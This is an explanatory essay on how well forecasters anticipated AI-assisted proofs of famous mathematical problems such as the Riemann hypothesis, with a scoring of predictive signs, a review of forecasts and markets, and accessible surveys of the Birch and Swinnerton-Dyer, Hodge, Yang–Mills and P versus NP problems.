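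### The Riemann hypothesis in July 2026

To see how these signs combine, we can score the Riemann hypothesis as it stood at the end of July 2026, before Claude's two-thirds theorem and OpenAI's October release. Each sign gets +1 if it was evidence that AI would solve the problem soon, −1 if it was evidence that AI would not, and 0 if nobody could tell.

The Riemann Hypothesis scored −1 for a finite witness because, although a counterexample would have settled it, hardly anyone expected one. In the Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters put the chance that it was true at 92%, assuming it was settled by 2100. Epoch AI left a counterexample search out of its benchmark because mathematicians broadly agreed that no counterexample existed.

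**Cheap checks: −1.** Computers could confirm that individual zeros lay on the line, but no number of confirmations would bring a proof closer.

**Scattered tools: 0.** The zeta function had links to algebraic geometry, noncommutative geometry and even physics. Nobody could say which of them mattered.

**Solved analogue: +1.** Mathematicians could try to imitate the proofs by Weil, Stepanov or Deligne.

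**Parts: −1.** Lagarias's inequality and Weil's positivity condition replaced the hypothesis with another statement that was just as hard. Neither divided the work.

**Steady progress: −1.** At the average rate since 1974, the proven share of zeros on the critical line would reach 100% around the year 2340, and even then a vanishing share of the zeros could lie off the line. There had been even less progress from the other direction. A proof that there are "no zeros to the right of 0.99999" would count as progress, according to a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics, but nobody had found one. Lack of effort may have been part of the reason, as the title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* suggests.

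The barrier score is +1 because no theorem ruled out a whole family of methods in the way the three barriers do for P versus NP. Comparison cases such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function showed only that certain ingredients were not enough for a proof.

**Missing objects: +1.** Riemann had defined everything in the statement by 1859.

The total is −1. Four signs were misleading: the problem lacked an expected witness, easy partial checks, a way to split it, and steady progress. The three favourable signs were correct, but two had been equally favourable in 1900 and the third, the solved analogue, had existed since the 1940s, so none of them gave anyone a reason to pick 2026.

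Zeros near 1 were not excluded until October, six weeks before the full proof. The earlier failure to exclude them might have seemed especially discouraging, because the natural order would be to rule out the zeros furthest from the critical line, then show that almost all zeros lie on it, and only then prove the hypothesis. By August, the share of zeros proven to lie on the line had reached only about two thirds, and Alpöge and Claude did not need to raise it to 100% before proving the hypothesis.

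### The same test on P versus NP

P versus NP makes a useful contrast, because its main difficulties were already well understood in July.

| Sign, as of July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | P versus NP |
|---|---|---|
| A finite witness is expected | −1 | −1 |
| Partial results can be checked cheaply | −1 | −1 |
| Relevant tools are scattered across fields | 0 | 0 |
| There is a solved analogue | +1 | −1 |
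| The problem splits into parts | −1 | −1 |
| Progress has been steady | −1 | −1 |
| No barrier is known | +1 | −1 |
| The objects in the statement exist | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −5 |

The Riemann hypothesis ranks ahead of P versus NP on these signs, which is correct so far. But in July, VP versus VNP would have had nearly the same scores as P versus NP, and AI solved it three days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. A forecaster who ruled out every problem with a total below −3 would have ruled out VP versus VNP too.

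The VP ≠ VNP proof also changed the score of P versus NP, although the problem itself has not changed since July. VP versus VNP now counts as a solved analogue, so the −1 in that row becomes +1 and the total rises to −3.

Hindsight affects such scores in several ways, including through the doubtful cells. Someone who knows how the Riemann proof went might be inclined to give the hypothesis +1 for scattered tools, because theta lifts and Stepanov's method came from different areas, and this would raise the total to 0. A sceptic in July could just as reasonably have given the solved analogue 0, because decades of effort had failed to carry it over, and this would lower the total to −2. The range from −2 to 0 depends entirely on these two judgements, which nobody recorded at the time.

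Hindsight can also change which version of a problem we score. In July, most specialists would have scored Navier–Stokes without an external force, since forcing was what Scientific American calls "the often-ignored piece of the Clay problem". The outlook for that version was mixed. After DeepMind's search for singularities, some experts expected computers to solve Navier–Stokes before any other great problem. But Scientific American described a February preprint by three mathematicians which suggested that such methods might be nowhere near a solution. If we score the forced version now, knowing it was the easier route, AI's success looks more predictable than it was in the summer.

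The list of signs has the same problem. Anyone could now replace "steady progress" with "few people are trying" and get a formula that fits the 2026 results much better, but the better fit wouldn't make it more trustworthy. In a fair test, several mathematicians would score a fixed list of open problems on fixed signs, publish the scores, and then wait to see which problems AI solves first.

### What forecasters expected

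Some people published predictions beforehand. In late summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). For 2030, the median expert answered 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%. For 2040, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports a median expert answer of 60%.

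Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 figure was low because a problem counts as solved only when Clay accepts the solution, and Clay's waiting period made that almost impossible by then. The 2030 figure was higher mainly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland also thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

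By its strict wording, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" despite AI's two solutions in 2026, so Mayland's 2% will count as an excellent forecast. The 2030 answers are harder to grade, because some panellists may have been predicting whether the problems would be solved by then, and others how quickly Clay's committees would act.

Another question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI to work without human help and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the estimated chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. Over the same period, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and disproved the unit distance conjecture. Only 14 people contributed to the first median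 and 17 to the second, so a few new forecasters could have caused the change.

On the same site, isinlor (2020) asked whether the next solution to a Millennium problem would come from AI. In November 2025 forecasters put the chance at 38%. In an earlier forecast, the 73 people who answered clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came.

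Prediction markets were more optimistic but inconsistent. One play-money market, Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 31% in July 2025. An almost identical one, Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 55% for the same years. The second offered broader ranges for the later dates, and each had only about 50 traders. For the Riemann hypothesis alone, the 16 traders in Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof by 2028 at 75% in February 2026. They gave 20% to people and AI working together, which is what happened, and 3% to AI alone. That market also required peer review and publication in a prestigious journal.

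Most forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved much later. Mowshowitz shows that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users don't keep their predictions up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat sooner.

### Measuring the surprise

We can compare forecasts by converting them into bits of surprise. An event with forecast probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise if it happens. A coin landing heads gives one bit. An event with a 10% forecast gives about 3.3 bits, slightly more than three heads in a row.

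In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that a certain level of effort would prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, and it called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A 0.05% chance is one in 2,000, about the same as the chance of flipping 11 heads in a row.

Claude's forecast looks far worse than Metaculus's median date of 2035, in large part because Claude's question covered only 40 days. If a median date nine years away means a constant chance of a proof in every period until then, the chance in any given 40 days would be about 0.84%, or 6.9 bits of surprise if a proof appeared. Claude's probability was about 17 times lower, which accounts for the other four bits. Shorter windows make an event more surprising when it occurs, so 11 bits for a 40-day question and 3.3 bits for a question about a whole year are not directly comparable.

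Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a 160-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless they have heard something. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's September run had been informative in the same way.

### Wrong signs or wrong pace

Most of these forecasts were too late, perhaps because the signs ranked problems badly and people misjudged which ones AI could solve. Alternatively, the ranking may have been roughly right, but people may have underestimated how fast AI would move down the list.

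An example shows how different these mistakes are. Suppose a forecaster ranks problems perfectly on a scale from 1 to 10 but expects AI to climb one level every three years. The forecaster will then expect problems at levels 2 and 6 to be solved 12 years apart. If AI climbs a level every month, it will solve them four months apart. The forecaster has the order right, but to everyone else the two problems will seem to have been solved at about the same time.

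There is good evidence that people underestimated the pace of AI progress, and it comes from forecasts that were not about search or insight. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament about existential risk that also included questions on AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level, which amounts to 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

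None of the eight signs describes the AI, so nobody could have used them to correct this error. Mathematicians had tests of AI's abilities, but these went out of date within months. Howlett (2026) described the difficulty in March in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In June, the best single model solved six of the ten problems published in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), and Nature reported the result under the title *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Five months later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares that proof with AI's Olympiad gold medals in mid-2025, when matching the world's best high-school students was still headline news.

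Even well-informed observers found the pace hard to follow from week to week. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a fair description of the two-thirds theorem, but the theorem also showed what Claude could do with a problem about the zeros, which turned out to be more useful for predicting what happened in November.

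But pace alone does not explain everything. If the ranking were right, AI should have solved most of the supposedly easier problems before it reached the harder ones. Instead, the October release settled Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, and three weeks later 51 of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures were still open. AI has also proved the lower bound for matrix multiplication but not P ≠ NP, which Aaronson had not expected to be much harder.

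The gap is partly due to computation, since the Erdős benchmark allowed far less per problem than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. But Astra failed repeatedly on most of the conjectures, which suggests that giving the same model more computation would not have closed the gap.

There are too few Millennium problems to settle whether the two kinds can be told apart in advance. Six were open at the start of 2026, so a person who picked two at random would have had a one-in-15 chance of naming Navier–Stokes and Riemann. Even a perfect prediction would therefore have provided only 3.9 bits of evidence.

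OpenAI's October run would make a much better test. Mathematicians who did not know the outcomes could score all of the roughly 4,000 problems on the eight signs, then check whether the 372 with published results had scored higher. This would require the list of failures, which OpenAI has not released. On the evidence available, the larger mistake was about how quickly AI would solve problems. The signs seem to help somewhat in predicting the order in which problems will be solved, but not enough to show that AI won't solve a particular problem in the next ten years.

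### A problem named in advance

If AI solves a famous problem, a sceptic can usually say afterwards that it must have been one of the easy ones, and that nobody would have heard about the problems AI failed to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this objection was reasonable until November 2026. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the Riemann hypothesis was different because it was "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign".

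The reasoning about selection is sound. Suppose there are 200 famous open problems and AI can solve 2% of them. The chance that it can solve at least one is about 98%, so a headline about a famous problem was almost certain to appear. The chance that it can solve a particular problem chosen beforehand is only 2%. If AI could solve half of all famous problems, that chance would be 50%. A solution to the chosen problem therefore favours the 50% estimate over the 2% estimate by a factor of 25, whereas a headline about some famous problem hardly favours either.

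The real factor is smaller because people had named several problems. If P versus NP, another obvious candidate, had been solved first, people could have said much the same about it. Claude and OpenAI's agents had also both tried the hypothesis without success before Alpöge found a workable approach.

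## The four Millennium problems still open

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Yang–Mills problem and P versus NP are still open, although AI has solved half of the Yang–Mills problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute names only Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in its update of 4 December. OpenAI put agents to work on every open Millennium problem at the start of September, so AI has attempted each of the other four at least once without fully solving it.

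On 15 September Bischoff ranked the five problems then open by how likely most experts thought AI was to solve them. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture ranked as the most likely, but AI next solved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer

An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation y² = x³ + ax + b whose right-hand side has no repeated root. In this problem a and b are fractions, and number theorists want to know how many rational points the curve has, meaning points whose coordinates are both fractions.

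The curve y² = x³ + x + 1, which also illustrated the Weil conjectures, contains the point P = (0, 1). The tangent there has slope 1/2 and meets the curve again at (1/4, 9/8). Reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives 2P = (1/4, −9/8). The line through P and 2P meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that point gives 3P = (72, 611). The next point is 4P = (−287/1296, 40879/46656).

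This sequence never repeats. If it did, nP would be the curve's point at infinity for some positive integer n, and the smallest such n would divide both the number of points on the curve modulo 3, which is 4, and the number modulo 5, which is 9. The only positive common divisor of 4 and 9 is 1. So the curve has infinitely many rational points.

Louis Mordell proved in 1922 that finitely many starting points always generate all the rational points on a curve in this way. The *rank* is the number of independent starting points that produce endless sequences. The rank of y² = x³ + x + 1 is 1, and P generates all its rational points. The rank of y² = x³ + 1 is 0, because its only rational points are (−1, 0), (0, ±1), (2, ±3) and the point at infinity. Nobody has proved that any method finds the rank of every curve.

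Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proposed in the 1960s that the rank can be read off from counts modulo primes. For a prime p, let N be the number of points modulo p, including the point at infinity, and let a = p + 1 − N. The curve's *L-function* is the product, over all primes, of

1 / (1 − a·p⁻ˢ + p^(1 − 2s))

with a slightly different factor for a few primes. At s = 1 this factor simplifies to p/N. For y² = x³ + x + 1, the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 give N = 4, 9, 5, 14, 18, 18, 21 and 28. Multiplying the eight fractions 3/4, 5/9, 7/5 and so on gives about 0.23. A curve with many rational points tends to have more than p points modulo p, which pushes the product towards zero. Strictly speaking, the product only makes sense for larger s, and mathematicians have to extend the function to s = 1, as they do with zeta.

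The precise conjecture is that near s = 1 the L-function behaves like c(s − 1)ʳ, where c is a nonzero constant and r is the rank.

In the 1980s Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin proved this whenever the order of the zero is 0 or 1. When it is 1, they use a rational point called a Heegner point, whose complexity is proportional to the slope of the L-function at s = 1. If the order is 2 or more, that slope is zero, so the Heegner point generates only finitely many others and gives no information about the rank. Manjul Bhargava, Christopher Skinner and Wei Zhang showed in 2014 that more than 66% of elliptic curves satisfy the conjecture, but all of those have rank 0 or 1. A full proof needs either another source of points for higher ranks or a method that doesn't require one.

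Leech and colleagues identify two related papers in OpenAI's October release as the inputs to the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals. One proves a "2-converse" theorem for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion, meaning curves that cross the horizontal axis at a rational point. The curve y² = x³ + 1 does so at (−1, 0), while y² = x³ + x + 1 does not. Kolyvagin's theorem deduces the rank from the L-function, whereas a converse theorem deduces the order of the L-function's zero from a Selmer group, an algebraic object that limits the rank from above. The prime 2 matters because Selmer groups at 2 are usually the easiest to compute, though many earlier theorems had to exclude that prime. The second paper, on "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2", concerns the link between symmetries of equations and modular forms, which mathematicians also use to extend L(s) to s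 = 1.

Converse-type theorems usually concern ranks 0 and 1, so they fill gaps in what was already the best-understood part of the conjecture. The Riemann proof doesn't cover the higher ranks either. Even a version for elliptic curves would only place the zeros on a line that includes s = 1, without determining how many zeros coincide at that point.

Still, there is a good case that this problem will be solved next. AI has had its greatest successes in number theory, both Anthropic and OpenAI have systems that can handle L-functions, and the difficulty is specific, since somebody has to replace the Heegner point. Since July, Alpöge and Claude have replaced Stepanov's derivatives with theta lifts, which weakens the objection that machines can't replace a missing object. But mathematicians have looked for a higher-rank substitute for the Heegner point since the 1980s, and if none exists in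 the form they expect, this could easily be the last of the four to be solved. On 11 September, 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026) reported rumours that both companies were making a final effort to prove the conjecture. Neither had announced a proof by early December.

### Hodge

The Hodge conjecture concerns smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex coordinates. Topologists describe the holes in such a shape with cohomology classes. Some of these classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations, and the conjecture gives a test for identifying those classes.

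The precise statement depends on the types of cohomology classes. Each complex coordinate z has a mirror image, its conjugate z̄, and a class splits into parts of type (p, q), where p and q count the z and z̄ directions involved. A smaller algebraic shape with p fewer complex dimensions than the whole always has a class of type (p, p) with whole-number coefficients. A *Hodge class* is any class of type (p, p) with rational coefficients. William Hodge conjectured that every Hodge class is a combination of the classes of smaller algebraic shapes, with fractions as coefficients.

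For example, the product of an elliptic curve with itself is a shape whose points are pairs (u, v) of points on the curve. Its classes in degree two form a six-dimensional space. Fixing v gives one Hodge class, fixing u gives another, and the diagonal, where u = v, gives a third. For most curves, every other Hodge class is a combination of these three. The curve y² = x³ + 1 has an extra symmetry, multiplying x by a complex cube root of 1, and the graph of this symmetry gives a fourth that is not a combination of the other three. In both cases, every Hodge class is a combination of classes given by algebraic curves, as the conjecture requires.

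Solomon Lefschetz proved in 1924 that this always works when p = 1. The conjecture therefore holds for every shape of up to three complex dimensions, and could first fail for two-dimensional pieces of four-dimensional shapes. Cao recounts in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that David Mumford and John Tate hoped in the 1960s to build all other Hodge classes from those Lefschetz had dealt with. Mumford then found a four-dimensional abelian variety, a higher-dimensional relative of an elliptic curve, with Hodge classes that can't be built this way. Tate told Weil about it in 1965, and Weil saw that it belonged to a family whose extra symmetry forces such classes to exist.

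These *Weil classes* became the natural place to look for a counterexample, but in 2025 Eyal Markman posted a proof that they satisfy the conjecture on four-dimensional abelian varieties. Two related conjectures are false. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch refuted the version with whole-number coefficients in 1962, and Claire Voisin showed in 2002 that the statement fails for a wider class of shapes that need not have polynomial equations. Those shapes are useful for testing proposed proofs, because an argument that also applied to them would have to be wrong.

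#### Certifying a counterexample

凤凰网 notes that experts disagree about whether the conjecture is true, and suggests that AI's computing power suits the search for a counterexample, because a single one would disprove it. A machine may be well suited to finding a candidate, but confirming it is much harder. A program that proposes a shape and a class must first prove that the class is exactly of type (p, p), which means that certain integrals equal zero. Numerical calculation can show that an integral is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but not that it is zero, so the program would need a reason why it vanishes, such as the symmetry in Weil's family.

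It then has to prove that no combination of smaller algebraic shapes produces the class. There are infinitely many such shapes, with equations of every degree, so a search can't certify a candidate by failing to find a combination that works. A search can eliminate a candidate if the class does come from an algebraic shape, because the equations of that shape are a finite witness.

To prove that a Hodge class is a counterexample, you need a property that every algebraic class has and this one lacks. Mathematicians know one such property. If you change the numbers in a shape's equations in a way that preserves all algebraic relations, for instance by replacing √2 with −√2, an algebraic class remains a Hodge class. A Hodge class that stopped being one under such a change would refute the conjecture. Deligne proved that this never happens on abelian varieties, so the test can't find a counterexample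 there. A machine would have to search less familiar shapes or find another test.

Rumours aside, there is a strong case that the Hodge conjecture will stay open longest. Experts don't agree on whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. A proof would have to produce algebraic shapes, for which there is no general recipe, and a refutation would have to rule out infinitely many of them. Someone who expects Hodge to be solved next can point to Palazzolo's September report of a coming solution and to the rumour, which opens Cao's essay, that OpenAI may have constructed a counterexample. According to Bischoff, OpenAI had told The New York Times of significant progress on a problem it did not name, but that may have been Yang–Mills, on which it published a result in October.

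### Yang–Mills

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their equations in 1954, and theories of this type now describe the forces between elementary particles. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) explains the idea by picturing a clock at every point of space, each set independently. Moving a particle from one point to another requires a rule for converting between the two clocks, and these rules make up the field. If you carry a reading around a small square and it comes back an hour off, the field there is not zero.

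In electromagnetism the conversions are like adding hours, so their order doesn't matter. In the theories Clay asks about, they are more like rotations of a solid object, where order matters. This makes the field act on itself.

A quantum theory averages over all possible fields. Fields can vary at arbitrarily small scales, and for decades nobody could define this average rigorously in four dimensions. Physicists avoid this difficulty by replacing spacetime with a grid, or *lattice*, that has one conversion rule for each link. A finite lattice has finitely many links, so the average is an ordinary integral that a computer can estimate. To construct the real theory, you have to shrink the spacing to zero, let the lattice grow to fill spacetime, and prove that the averages approach a limit that satisfies the axioms of quantum field theory. The limit must also be nontrivial, meaning that the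 fields still interact. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that a simpler four-dimensional theory loses all its interactions in this limit.

A solution to the Clay problem must prove that a nontrivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime for every compact simple group, the kind of group that can supply the conversion rules. It must also prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, a number Δ > 0 such that every state except empty space has energy at least Δ.

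The second part is surprising because gluons, the particles of the field that binds quarks, have no mass of their own. Most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion and interaction of the particles inside protons and neutrons (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*). Physicists expect that without quarks, gluons would form clumps, the lightest of which has mass Δ. A mass gap also makes field values at distant points nearly independent. Their correlation falls roughly like e^(−Δr) with the distance r, so going from r = 1/Δ to r = 10/Δ reduces it about 8,000-fold. In a simple theory with massless particles, where correlations fall like 1/r², the same increase reduces them only 100-fold.

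#### The half that OpenAI proved

On 26 October, in the same announcement as its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI reported that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang-Mills problem. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes this as a subproblem of a larger result that also covers quantum chromodynamics (the theory with quarks included) and possible completions of the Standard Model. OpenAI gave its material to five physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, wrote Clay's official description of the problem with Edward Witten. The informal proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

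The committee concentrated on what the Lean theorem meant. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

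AI has constructed the object whose absence seemed to make this problem especially hard. The mass gap is still unproven, so DoNews describes OpenAI as having answered only half of the question.

#### Craig's lattice proposal

A separate result from October is easy to confuse with this one. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) describes a preprint by Nathaniel Craig, who is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. The Standard Model treats left-handed and right-handed matter particles differently, but putting a left-handed particle on a lattice in the most natural way produces an unwanted right-handed partner. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger had developed a way to avoid the partner, but it required a consistent choice of a quantity called a phase, and nobody knew how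 to make that choice for the full Standard Model. Craig had a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the work on the detailed proof.

The preprint offers a candidate definition of the Standard Model that does not treat its interactions as small corrections. It does not contribute much to the Clay problem, which concerns a field with no matter particles and so does not involve the distinction between left- and right-handed matter particles. A lattice definition is also only the starting point for the limit described above, and defining a theory doesn't show that it has a mass gap.

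#### Why the gap may be harder

Physicists have long been able to prove a gap on a lattice when the interaction is strong. But as the lattice spacing goes to zero, the interaction strength g on the lattice must also go to zero. The gap, measured in lattice spacings, should then shrink roughly like e^(−c/g²) for some constant c. If c is 1, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ when g² is 0.1 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when g² is 0.01. Because it shrinks faster than any power of g, the usual method of calculating one power of g at a time cannot reveal it.

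The lattice version of electromagnetism also has a gap when the interaction is strong, but Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer proved in the early 1980s that the gap disappears when the interaction is weak. A proof for Yang–Mills has to use the fact that the order of the conversions matters, which it doesn't in electromagnetism. Otherwise the same proof would apply to electromagnetism, where its conclusion is false.

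Yang–Mills is a strong candidate to be solved next because half of it is done, the construction is public, and computer simulations strongly suggest that the gap exists. However, the two halves concern different scales. The existence proof must control very short distances, where the force is weak, while the gap depends on long distances, where it is strong. The work already done may therefore help little in proving the gap.

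### P versus NP and its market price

The three barriers are the main reason to expect P versus NP to stay open for a long time. The main reason to expect a solution soon is the proof of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's lower bound of 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) is slightly stronger than OpenAI's, which has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson. If c is 1 and n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the two bounds are only n¹⁰ and about n^5.6. But any bound that eventually outgrows every polynomial is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, and an equally weak bound for ordinary circuits would prove P ≠ NP.

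By 2022 the best such bound for ordinary circuits, for any problem in NP, was about 3.1n gates. That looks far short of what a proof would need, but the general bound for algebraic circuits had been nearly as weak, at about n log n since 1983, until AI raised it beyond every polynomial in one step. It is unclear whether the method carries over to ordinary circuits. Aaronson suspects that the VP ≠ VNP arguments get past an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but cannot yet explain how. If the explanation depends on algebra, the method may be useless for ordinary programs.

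On 25 November, the day after this assessment, Aaronson wrote that for the first time "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far", according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). By then traders had come to a similar view. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has contracts on whether someone will resolve P versus NP by various dates. In the week of the Riemann and VP ≠ VNP announcements, the price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, according to a post by Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes. The price for a resolution before 2027 was 16%, with 37 days to go. Mowshowitz reads these contracts as also requiring someone to verify the proof by the deadline. Verification could take days with a Lean proof, but would take at least two years under Clay's rules.

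If the chance of a solution were the same every day, the 50% price for the 402 days until 2028 would imply about 6% for the first 37 days, but the market price for those days was 16%. A 16% chance every 37 days would imply about 85% by 2028. Traders were therefore betting that a proof was much more likely in December than in a typical month of 2027.

This could be reasonable if somebody already had a proof. Basu and Sabin describe widespread suspicion that the companies have published only a fraction of their results, and Aaronson was "virtually certain" that they were holding back discoveries in cryptography. But breaking a code is not the same as settling P versus NP. And a company that kept a proof secret because it considered the proof dangerous would be unlikely to publish it before New Year.

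Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction. He thought the earlier 5% was too low but 16% was too high, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. He learned of the market only from McKenzie's post, which suggests that few people had been watching the old price. The jump is evidence that informed people changed their minds in November, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Famous problems outside the prize list

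The Clay problems are a small part of the problems still open. The 6 October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) marks 238 of its 500 entries as open and another 243 as open with special cases solved. Some of the best-known problems can be stated in one sentence, but those are not the ones AI has solved first.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. By 2013 computers had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The number 100 is such a sum in six ways, from 3 + 97 to 47 + 53, and larger even numbers usually have many more, so hardly anyone expects a counterexample. The weaker statement that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes is a theorem, and Quanta Magazine reports that a computer had verified Helfgott's proof of it by 10 November. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis gives a second proof of this theorem, because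 four mathematicians deduced it from that hypothesis in 1997. Nobody has made a similar deduction for two primes, and the known methods for that case leave errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million, and others soon reduced the figure to 246. The usual tool is a sieve, which removes the multiples of small primes from a list of numbers. Selberg showed that sieves alone can't separate numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. In 1973, Chen Jingrun proved that p + 2 has at most two prime factors for infinitely many primes p, which seems to be as far as this limitation allows.

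The Collatz conjecture needs even less mathematics to state. If a positive whole number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A number that led to a different loop would disprove the conjecture, and a finite calculation could confirm it. A number whose sequence grew forever would also disprove it, but no finite calculation could confirm that. If you subtract 1 instead of adding it, the claim is false, because 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5. A proof must therefore depend on the difference between adding and subtracting 1. John Conway showed that no program can answer questions of this general type in every case.

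Nobody had announced a proof of the two-prime Goldbach, twin prime or Collatz conjectures by early December. The next number theory announcement concerned the abc conjecture, which dates from 1985. For whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture limits how large c can be compared with the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is only 30. The conjecture implies that such extreme cases are rare.

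Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December Alpöge announced a proof of the abc conjecture and several other results, obtained with a colleague and heavy use of Claude. Raw Story's list of results does not include the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Alpöge wrote that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition", but had released only the statements, with a placeholder in the Lean code in place of each proof. Until the proofs appear, nobody else can check how much they depend on that definition.
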